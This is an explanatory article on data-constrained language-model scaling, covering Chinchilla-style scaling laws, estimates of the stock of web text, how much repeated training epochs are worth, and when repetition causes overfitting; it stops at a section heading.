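# Data-constrained scaling: how far compute can replace unique training tokens

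## Loss, compute, tokens, and when unique text runs short

Data-constrained scaling is the study of how to improve a language model when distinct text is scarcer than computing power. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one piece at a time. For several years, developers could reliably build better models by enlarging the network and using more computation to train it on more text. This approach was based on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs and use to predict how good a larger model will be. Most of these formulas assume that the model trains on each piece of text only once.

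The supply of human-written text is limited, and spending on computation grows far faster than the web does. A developer who runs short of fresh text but still has computing power can train on the same text again, use a training method that learns more from each pass, or have a model write new text from the old. Each option can substitute for some amount of fresh text, but researchers disagree about how much. The amount matters for forecasts of AI progress based on computing power, because they usually assume there will be enough text.

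### The quantities in a training run

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that a token averages about 0.8 English words. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the distinct text available, each counted once. Training tokens (D) are all the tokens the model processes, including repeats. An epoch is one pass over the whole corpus, so R epochs give D = RU. With a single epoch, D equals U, which is why older work on scaling rarely separated them.

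Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Compute (C) is the count of arithmetic operations in training, in FLOP. In a dense model every parameter works on every token. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward calculation that adjusts the parameters takes about four more. That gives the approximation which nearly everyone in the field uses:

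C ≈ 6ND

The usual measure of success is held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text outside its training set. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging over many tokens. The result is in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, on a geometric average. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model can compress the information in text. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model only predicts text. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

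### Why compute alone seems to set the loss

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the fit that became the standard one, named after their model Chinchilla. They trained models of fixed size on varying amounts of text, then varied size and text together at fixed compute, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively. All five constants (E, A, B, α and β) are fitted.

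Now suppose that a developer has a budget C and as much fresh text as they like. Since ND = C/6, choosing N also fixes D. A bigger network lowers the size penalty and raises the text penalty, and the total is smallest where a slight change in N gains exactly as much on one as it loses on the other. That happens where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, write out the solution:

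N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = G⁻¹(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting these back into the law leaves

L(C) = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

with K a constant that gathers up the fitted numbers. N and D have dropped out. For every budget there is one best loss, and a chart of loss against compute is a single smooth curve. This is the sense in which compute "determines" how good a model is, and it holds only for a developer who always picks the best N and D.

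The exponents on parameters (N) and tokens (D) are close in practice. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, quote 0.34 for Chinchilla's parameter exponent. If both were 0.34, the exponent on compute would be 0.17, and ten times the compute would remove about a third of the loss above E. With equal exponents, N and D each grow as the square root of C. Following the curve L(C) through a hundredfold increase in compute therefore takes ten times as many tokens, all of them new, but the curve has no term for whether that many new tokens exist.

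If only U tokens of text are available and the model reads them once, further compute can only be used to train a larger network, and the loss cannot fall below E + B/U^β. With equal exponents, the penalties for limited model size and limited data are equal at the best balance, so even an infinitely large network could at most halve the loss above E. Balanced scaling would need about 60 times the compute for the same improvement. Villalobos and colleagues, who call this strategy undertraining, reach a similar figure from Hoffmann's fit. They find that with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, growing the model alone is equivalent to up to about two more orders of magnitude of balanced scaling, after which the gains level off.

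Chinchilla shows how much the balance between model size and training data matters. Muennighoff and colleagues recount that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a similar compute budget because its developers trained it on four times as much text.

### The arithmetic at 20 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann's work led to a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², or equivalently C = 0.3D². A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A run on 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters and takes about 2.7×10^28 FLOP. Using 16 times as much text therefore takes about 270 times as much compute.

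Developers often depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. A smaller model is cheaper to run after training, so it can make sense to train one on far more text than the training budget alone would justify, a practice called overtraining. Kim and colleagues put current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model has about 10 times the Chinchilla ratio and the 8-billion-parameter model close to 100 times. At a ratio of τ, a training run with compute C uses √(τC/6) tokens, so five times the ratio means a little over twice the text for the same compute.

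Sparse models push in the same direction for a different reason. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The compute per token depends on the parameters the token passes through, called active parameters, so C ≈ 6ND still holds if N counts only those. But the whole network can store much more than its active parameters alone could. If a sparse model with N active parameters performs like a dense one with κN, its size penalty falls to A/(κN)^α with no extra compute. The text penalty stays the same, so the best use of the compute budget shifts toward more text. With α = β, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by a factor of κ, and the compute at which a given stock of text runs out falls by the same factor.

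Outsiders mostly have to guess how large κ is in frontier models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov assumes a model with eight times as many total as active parameters. Nesov had earlier used a ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter for such a model and now leans toward 60, which is still well above 20.

### How much text there is

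The most widely cited estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) starts from the size of Google's index, which it estimates at about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these figures out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the open web archive from which most public datasets are derived, holds about 130 trillion.

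Much of that is junk. There is no agreed measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues look at how much text researchers could discard before models got worse. They conclude that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable without much loss, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens at the median. They then adjust for repetition, since training for a few epochs on the same text does little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggested that repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by roughly 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of that range to 5, because higher gains would take a very wasteful number of passes.

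The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is the figure most people quote, and it already includes the benefit of repetition, so anyone who treats it as the amount of distinct text and plans to repeat it four times is counting the same gain twice.

Projected demand is the average of two projections. One extends the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from some 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other forecasts compute and converts it to tokens with D = √(20C/6). The median date for demand to reach the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. In 2028 the stock is around 400 trillion tokens and the largest training run uses about 5×10^28 FLOP. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027 and lowers the compute to about 6×10^27 FLOP. Hundredfold overtraining would have used up the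 stock by 2025.

The table applies the simple formula to 100 trillion tokens, a mid-range value for distinct usable text, and to 300 trillion tokens, the effective stock.

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens in a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute that uses 100T tokens | Compute that uses 300T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense, Chinchilla ratio) | 18T | 3.0×10^27 | 2.7×10^28 |
| 60 (sparse, Nesov's current guess) | 32T | 1.0×10^27 | 9.0×10^27 |
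| 100 (dense, overtrained fivefold) | 41T | 6.0×10^26 | 5.4×10^27 |
| 120 (sparse, Nesov's earlier guess) | 45T | 5.0×10^26 | 4.5×10^27 |

These projected dates have changed before. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the first projection by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of good data had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Other researchers later found that carefully filtered web text can beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the finding on repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Both increases came from a better understanding of how to use existing text. The usable stock therefore depends partly on training methods, and further work on them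 could move the dates again.

The range has not narrowed much since. Stanford's annual AI Index repeated the 2026–2032 window in its 2026 edition, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counts images, video and audio, and estimates a supply equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. That is enough for training runs of 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP, a more than three-thousandfold range that reflects how little is known about the value of data other than text. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) still thought scaling would likely continue to 2030.

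The growth rates are much more certain. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 1.03-fold a year and pretraining compute fourfold. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, fourfold compute requires twice the text, so demand doubles each year while supply grows by about 3%. Villalobos and colleagues allow for supply growth anywhere from 0% to 10% and report that their conclusions are not very sensitive to it. Supply is also hard to speed up by spending money. They calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms hold more text, perhaps enough to bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens. But using it would be a grave breach of privacy, it is split among several competing companies, and all of it together would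 delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### Whether the limit binds in 2026

The direct check, comparing training-set sizes with the stock, is no longer possible for the best-known models. Analytics Drift, a news site, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing the dataset sizes of their latest models. Among the models that Villalobos and colleagues tallied in 2024, the largest reported sets were 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 12 trillion for DBRX, a Databricks model. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose developers gave no figure, they inferred about 13 trillion from an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP each.

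The same inference works for 2026, because Anthropic has released a bound on compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance marks, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so pretraining alone used less. At 20 tokens per parameter, these models would have processed at most 18 trillion tokens, and at Nesov's ratios for sparse models, at most 32 to 45 trillion. These totals are all below 50 trillion, the low end of the range for distinct usable text. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the total stock of text was not the binding limit for most Claude models in 2026.

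That conclusion is tentative. Compute alone doesn't cap the number of tokens, because the cap also depends on the size of the network, which Anthropic does not publish. At a bit over 200 tokens per parameter, the ratio for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version, a run of 10^26 FLOP would process around 60 trillion tokens. Also, "most" leaves out the largest models, which would hit the limit first. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute, and works through an example with 3×10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5. He guesses 1.5×10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027. At 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, that run would need about 120 to 170 trillion tokens, which is within the range for all the distinct usable text on the indexed web. These are one outsider's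 guesses, but they suggest that the largest models are one or two generations away from the limit.

The trend behind the 2028 date also implies much more compute than most of 2026's Claude models used. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach about 58 trillion in 2026, and a training run on that many tokens at the Chinchilla ratio would take 10^27 FLOP. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, and no more than about twice the estimated compute of GPT-4.

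They are still far better models than GPT-4, and effective compute accounts for the difference. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a new method reaches with 10^25 FLOP the loss that used to take 10^26, its efficiency gain is 10, and a run of 10^26 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 10^27. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that such gains have come at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with a wide interval from 0.1 to 0.8. A method's multiplier also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little or not at all in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

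Gains in effective compute can reduce or increase the need for text, depending on their source. A run's physical compute and ratio of tokens to parameters determine how many tokens it uses. A method that reaches the same loss with less physical compute at the same ratio therefore needs less text. Switching to sparse models also raises effective compute, but it increases the amount of text used for a given amount of physical compute.

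Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest account of the article, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, demand for public text could stay in the tens of trillions of tokens and the 2028 crossing might come years later. But a laboratory that had already used up its best text would also see little point in larger runs and would put its compute into experiments and synthetic data instead. Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether better algorithms or a shortage of good text is the more accurate explanation.

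### The scarcer stocks

Unique text already runs short in some specialist areas, such as mathematics. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a mathematical collection on which Kim and colleagues tested their methods, has 73 billion tokens, about 0.4% of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at the Chinchilla ratio. A developer who wants mathematics to make up a tenth of such a run would have to train on that collection about 25 times or find the rest elsewhere.

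The supply of text varies even more by language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English. If that share held for tokens, which is a rough assumption, the indexed web would contain 6 to 7 trillion Chinese tokens, and perhaps 1 to 3 trillion after filtering. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over 3 trillion tokens would take less than 3×10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the compute in a current frontier run. Much Chinese writing is also on WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

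Unique text runs short much sooner in languages like Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering a standard web corpus leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for each. By their coefficients, the best model trained on a single pass through that much text has about 7 million parameters and takes about 4×10^15 FLOP to train, less than a ten-billionth of 10^26 FLOP. Training a better Basque model requires repeating the text, using text from other languages, or generating more.

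## How fast repeated tokens lose value: the effective-data law

Repeating the corpus is the simplest of these options, but until 2023 most developers of large models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all. The developers of Galactica, a 2022 family of models for scientific text, did make 4.25 passes over their corpus, but they had no matching run on fresh text, so nobody could tell how much the extra passes had helped compared with new data. To measure this, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They condensed the results into a formula that estimates how many fresh tokens a given number of repeated tokens is worth.

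### Three ways of measuring a repeat

One set of experiments fixed the corpus at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion unique tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs. The results show how a developer with no more text should divide extra compute between a larger model and more epochs.

In another set of experiments, they fixed the compute, model size and number of training tokens, and varied only how many of those tokens were unique. Any difference in held-out loss therefore comes from repetition alone. They used three model sizes: 2.8 billion parameters trained on 55 billion tokens, 4.2 billion on 84 billion, and 8.7 billion on 178 billion. All three are close to the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. For the largest model, the 178 billion tokens could all be different, or they could be about 4 billion tokens seen 44 times.

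Finally, they fitted a formula to 182 of their runs. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They made each smaller corpus a subset of the larger ones, and they always repeated the whole corpus, reshuffling it after each epoch. Training loss would have been misleading because the models with the least unique text had the lowest training loss. Those models were overfitting, which means they learned the particular texts at the expense of language in general.

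### From a constant decay to a formula

The formula assumes that each pass over a token uses up a constant fraction δ of what the model can still learn from it. Each pass is then worth 1 − δ times as much as the one before. If the first pass over U tokens is worth U, the second is worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. The effective data D' after R epochs, or R − 1 repeats, is the sum:

D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)·U

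This is a geometric series, which adds up to

D' = U + U·((1 − δ)/δ)·(1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))

As R grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so all the repeats together can never add more than (1 − δ)/δ times U. Muennighoff and colleagues call that limit R*. When δ is small, it is close to 1/R*, and 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*). With those substitutions the sum becomes

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

D' then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, so the text penalty becomes B/D'^β. With one epoch, D' equals U and the formula reduces to the original. With a few repeats and a large R*, D' is nearly RU, so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones.

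The exponential approximation introduces little error. With δ = 0.25 and five epochs, the exact series gives 3.05U and the exponential form gives 3.21U, which changes the text penalty by less than 2%. The fit put R* at 15.4, so δ is about 0.06 and each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. The paper's main text mistakenly gives the fraction lost per repeat as 1 − 1/R*, which would be 94%, but the derivation in the appendix gives about 1/R*.

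### What R* means

The table applies the formula to a corpus of 1 trillion unique tokens, with R* rounded to 15. The token value η is the average worth of all repeated tokens so far, as a fraction of a fresh token's worth. The last column gives the worth of the next repeated token.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Token value (η) | Worth of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2T | 2.0T | 0.97 | 0.94 |
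| 4 | 4T | 3.7T | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 8T | 6.6T | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 16T | 10.5T | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 40T | 14.9T | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| No limit | No limit | 16T | 0 | 0 |

Going from 16 epochs to 40 means processing another 24 trillion tokens to gain 4.4 trillion effective ones. The effective total never exceeds 16 trillion, however many epochs are run.

R* is what physicists call a mean lifetime, although Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as roughly the "half-life" of repeated data. In the formula, the next token after R − 1 repeats is worth e^(−(R−1)/R*) of a fresh one. After R* repeats (about 15), that is 1/e, or about 37%, while the repeats up to that point have been worth 63% on average. The next token's value falls to one half after about 10 repeats, and the average falls to one half after about 24.

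In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated data with actual one-epoch runs of the same model. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four to ten epochs, far sooner than the 25 or so that the formula implies. The two studies agree much better on the second epoch, where Chai and Xiong found that a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens and the formula gives 0.97.

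### Parameters that outgrow the text

A model can also be too large for its corpus. Under the Chinchilla formula, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus has a billion tokens or just one. That can't be right, since the extra 9 billion parameters have nothing left to learn from a single token. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore gave parameters a matching rule. They take U_N, the model size that the Chinchilla formula pairs with U tokens, and count every parameter beyond it as excess:

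N' = U_N + U_N·R*_N·(1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/R*_N))

For a model no larger than U_N, N' is simply N. The fit gave R*_N = 5.3, so excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens, and N' can never exceed 6.3 times U_N. A corpus of 1 trillion tokens pairs with about 51 billion parameters, which puts the ceiling at about 320 billion effective parameters. The complete fitted law is

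L = 1.87 + 521/N'^0.353 + 1488/D'^0.353

Because N' and D' both level off, the law has a loss floor for any fixed corpus. Unlimited parameters and epochs would remove about 55% of the best one-epoch model's loss above 1.87 nats. With 1 trillion unique tokens, the loss would fall from 2.04 to 1.95 nats, but the compute required grows without limit as the loss nears the floor.

The widely used R* of 15 is uncertain because other ways of fitting the law give very different values. The law explains 78% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs. When the researchers let only repeated tokens lose value, and not excess parameters, the best R* fell to 2.9 and the law explained 74%. When they fitted the exact geometric series, it explained 81%, but δ was 0.0104, which corresponds to an R* of about 95. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*,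 refitted the law to a slightly different selection of the same runs and got an R* of 24 or 39, depending on whether excess parameters also lose value.

At four epochs, the value of R* matters little unless it is at the low end. Effective data is 3.9 times U with an R* of 95, 3.7 times with 15, and 2.9 times with 2.9. At 40 epochs, the same values give 33, 15 and 4 times U. R* also depends heavily on the parameter term fitted with it, so using R* = 15 without that term leaves out half of the law.

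### The four-epoch result

The study's best-known finding comes from the fixed-compute runs and doesn't depend on the formula. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Four epochs also did not clearly lower scores on 19 language tasks. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the average was 26.2 with fresh text and 26.8 after four epochs, but fell to 22.4 at 14 epochs and 18.3 at 44. The smaller models, most of them trained with five different random seeds, followed the same pattern, as did models trained on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus.

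The 0.5% gap understates the effect of repetition, because most of the loss is a part that no model can remove. The gap is 0.011 or 0.012 nats, while the entire penalty for limited text at 178 billion tokens is only 0.16 nats by the published coefficients, so repetition raised that penalty by about 7%. Training the same model once on roughly 146 billion fresh tokens would have had the same effect. By this estimate, the 134 billion repeated tokens were worth about 0.75 times as much as fresh ones, compared with 0.91 in the table. The complete law comes closer to the measured gap, predicting about 0.7%, because it also discounts excess parameters, and 8.7 billion is nearly four times the number it pairs with 44 billion tokens.

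Training for four epochs is therefore worthwhile for anyone who cannot get more text, although repeated text is less useful than new text. The evidence comes from models below 9 billion parameters at a single ratio of tokens to parameters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from a different fitted law and concludes that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that fewer epochs are advisable for larger models and for higher ratios.

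### Small corpora, and where to spend the compute

Repetition helps most when text is very scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on the corpus of 100 million tokens, the size of the Basque one. The 7-million-parameter model suited to a single pass reached a loss of 8.10, while the best model reached 3.72. The best model used roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 times as many epochs. The researchers estimated that it used around 7,000 times as much compute, although multiplying their two ranges gives only 400 to 3,600 times. With 400 million tokens the loss fell from 6.10 to 3.26, and with 1.5 billion it fell from 4.36 to 2.86.

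Hidden duplicates in the web text do not seem to explain the pattern. When the researchers removed them and retrained a 146-million-parameter model, 59 epochs still worked best. But the formula fits poorly at this scale. It predicts a loss of about 6.1 for the one-epoch model, whose actual loss was 8.10, and a minimum possible loss of 3.88, but the best model's loss was lower than that.

The formula also implies how to split compute between model size and epochs. At first, the two should grow together, as in the Chinchilla rule. But R*_N is smaller than R*, so extra parameters lose value sooner than extra epochs do, and from then on more of the compute should go to epochs.

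To check this, the researchers trained two models on 25 billion unique tokens, each with a budget of 9.3×10^21 FLOP. The model sized by the Chinchilla rule, with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs, reached a loss of 2.376. The model sized by their own law, with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs, reached 2.359. It has 27% fewer parameters, so it also takes less compute to run. But the margin in loss is 0.7%, not much more than the gap they consider negligible in the four-epoch result, and it rests on one run of each model. The smaller model's lead is larger on the task average, 25.9 to 23.5, but most of that difference comes from two test sets with 56 and 277 questions.

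Muennighoff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Galactica, whose largest model had 120 billion parameters and saw 106 billion unique tokens 4.25 times. Under their law, the best choice for the same compute would have been about 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs. They do not expect those exact numbers to hold, since they fitted the law to web pages and Galactica learned mostly from scientific text. Galactica's developers had stopped training because held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar bumps in their own runs, but the loss soon started falling again. Their advice to favour more epochs over more parameters may still be wrong, since Lovelace and colleagues find that it reverses when the underlying Chinchilla constants come from the study's own one-epoch runs instead of Hoffmann's.

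### Code and looser filters

Code can also make up for a shortage of text. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the total at 84 billion tokens and replaced between 10% and 90% of the web text with Python code. For the 4.2-billion-parameter model, replacing half the text did not lower the average score on the 19 language tasks, which was 22.1 with no code and 23.8 with 50%. Much of the gain came from bAbI, a reasoning test on which the score rose from 0 to 23. The web text came from C4, whose creators had removed everything that looked like code. The researchers suggest that code teaches a model to keep track of a changing state.

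From this they conclude that code can double the supply of tokens, and that doubling a corpus with code and then repeating it four times should be as good as having eight times as much unique data. That is too generous, because by their own formula four epochs multiply the data by 3.7, so the combined factor is at most 7.4. The claim that code doubles the supply is also based on task scores. On held-out web text, models trained with more code had higher loss, so a token of code is worth less than a fresh token of prose as measured by D'. The result was also weaker in the smaller model, with 2.8 billion parameters, where replacing half the text with code lowered the average score from 20.9 to 19.9, or from 22.0 to 20.1 without bAbI, although the researchers ran most of these mixtures only once.

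Later work also points to a smaller share of code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, puts the best proportion for language tasks at 15% to 25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code at 1 billion parameters. As the share of code rose, scores fell on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday physical reasoning, but tended to rise on several other commonsense tests. When prose is very scarce, repeating it appears to work better than adding code. In the Muennighoff experiments, a 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens of web text repeated 14 times scored 20.6 on average, against 19.3 for one trained on about 8 billion tokens of web text once, with Python making up the other 90% of its data.

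A developer can also recover text by filtering less, but whether this helps depends on the filter. Deduplication, which removed every C4 document that shared a 100-character passage with another, left 21 billion tokens. Four passes over them gave a lower average score than the unfiltered text, 20.5 against 22.2. Deduplication did help on OSCAR, which is noisier. The other filter kept the quarter of C4 that was most predictable to a small model trained on Wikipedia. Two passes over those 44 billion tokens raised the 4.2-billion-parameter model's average to 25.3, but made almost no difference at 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers recommend filtering only noisy data, yet the result for the larger model suggests that training twice on good text can work better than training once on ordinary text.

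### The runs that the law leaves out

The formula never gives a repeated token negative value. D' only grows with more epochs, so the predicted loss can fall or level off but cannot rise. In the experiments, the actual loss often rose. The models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training, and the formula badly underestimates their final loss. With 100 million tokens, too many parameters or epochs also raised the loss, and several models got worse at about 200 epochs before improving again.

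Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this, and they removed most such runs before fitting. They also tried a second formula in which the exponents α and β shrink with repetition, so that loss can eventually rise. They fitted it to 296 runs, 114 more than in the main fit, including the harmful ones. They dropped it because its predicted gains from repetition faded much too slowly. They argue that the omission matters little in practice, because a developer can stop training or choose a smaller model. They also argue that stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) would probably turn the rise into a plateau, but they did not test this directly.

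*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rose after too many repeats, on both specialised text and general web text, whereas decay formulas predict a plateau. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-epoch counterpart on the same text ended with a higher loss than that counterpart, so the extra passes did net harm. A developer can stop training when held-out loss starts to rise, but can't use the formula to tell in advance whether a planned model size and number of epochs will lead to that rise.

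## When repetition makes a model worse: the overfitting law

A formula can predict that rise only if it allows loss to go up as well as down. Lovelace and colleagues published one in May 2026, and it changes the advice on how to allocate compute when the corpus is fixed. It attributes the rise to overfitting, which grows with model size as well as the number of epochs.

### Why training loss falls while held-out loss rises

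Each training step adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the next token in the training text. A model can achieve this by learning a pattern that also holds in other text, such as a rule of grammar, or by storing what comes next in that passage. During the first epoch, storing a passage lowers the training loss only if the passage appears again. From the second epoch on, every passage has appeared before, so stored passages also lower the training loss. They don't help with new text and can do harm, because a model that has memorized one continuation may give it too high a probability elsewhere. This can make the loss on the correct token large. For example, if the model gives that token a probability of 0.1%, its loss is 6.9 nats.

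Early repeats of the data still teach a model general patterns, and held-out loss falls, but later there is little left to learn except the passages themselves. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. Held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. In a 100-epoch run from *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and later climbed well above the single-epoch baseline.

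Model size matters because memorizing data takes capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of a GPT-style model at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 250 million parameters can hold about 900 million bits. Lovelace and colleagues' fit puts the unpredictable part of web text at 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, per token. A corpus of 200 million tokens therefore contains about 530 million bits that a model can only memorize. The 250-million-parameter model could store all of them, while a model with 25 million parameters could store about a sixth. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of any size could store about 7% of the unpredictable bits in its corpus. These figures are rough because a model also needs capacity for general patterns, but they suggest why the ratio of parameters to unique tokens governs overfitting.

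Memorised text explains only part of the late rise in loss. The rise shrank when Yang and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models trained independently on the same text. Averaging does not remove errors that the shared text causes in every model, so some of the rise must come from random error specific to each model, which further training amplifies.

### Early evidence that larger models suffer more

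In the first systematic study of the effect, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), Xue, Fu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, a family of Google models that learn to fill in masked stretches of text. They used subsets of C4 with about 34 billion, 537 million and 134 million tokens, and made 1, 64 and 256 passes over them respectively, so that every model of a given size had the same compute. Models trained on less unique text did worse, and the drop was greater for larger models. The largest, T5-XL, did worse when trained on 134 million tokens than T5-Large did on 537 million, despite using more compute.

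Repetition also hurt performance on a practical task. T5-Base, the smallest model, predicted 64.6% of masked tokens correctly after one pass over the large subset and 61.7% after 256 passes over the smallest subset. After both versions were trained to answer questions on a standard reading test, the one trained on repeated data scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0. However, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that task performance typically starts to fall much later than held-out loss starts to rise. That study used diffusion models, which reconstruct masked text in any order. They also overfit sooner when they are larger or have less unique text.

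Xue and colleagues separated the effects of parameter count and compute per token, which both rise with model size. They changed the number of parameters at nearly constant compute by making layers share parameters or adding experts. The version with half the parameters suffered less from repetition, while the mixture-of-experts version with twice as many overfitted badly. When they raised the compute per token two- and fourfold at a similar number of parameters, they saw no clear increase in the damage from repetition. A sparse model with 701 million parameters overfitted almost exactly like a dense one with 784 million, although it used only 39% of the compute. Sparse models therefore seem to overfit according to their total parameters, even though only the active ones count towards compute. If that holds for current sparse models, the models that need the most text would also tolerate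 repetition least.

Better text helped little, since T5-Base degraded about as much when Xue and colleagues repeated a Wikipedia sample of the same size. Kim and colleagues later saw the same effect of model size in models that predict the next token. When they trained all their models for four epochs, training loss fell as the models got larger, but held-out loss eventually rose. Their largest model was also unusually shallow for its width, which may have contributed to the rise.

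### A penalty that grows with repetition

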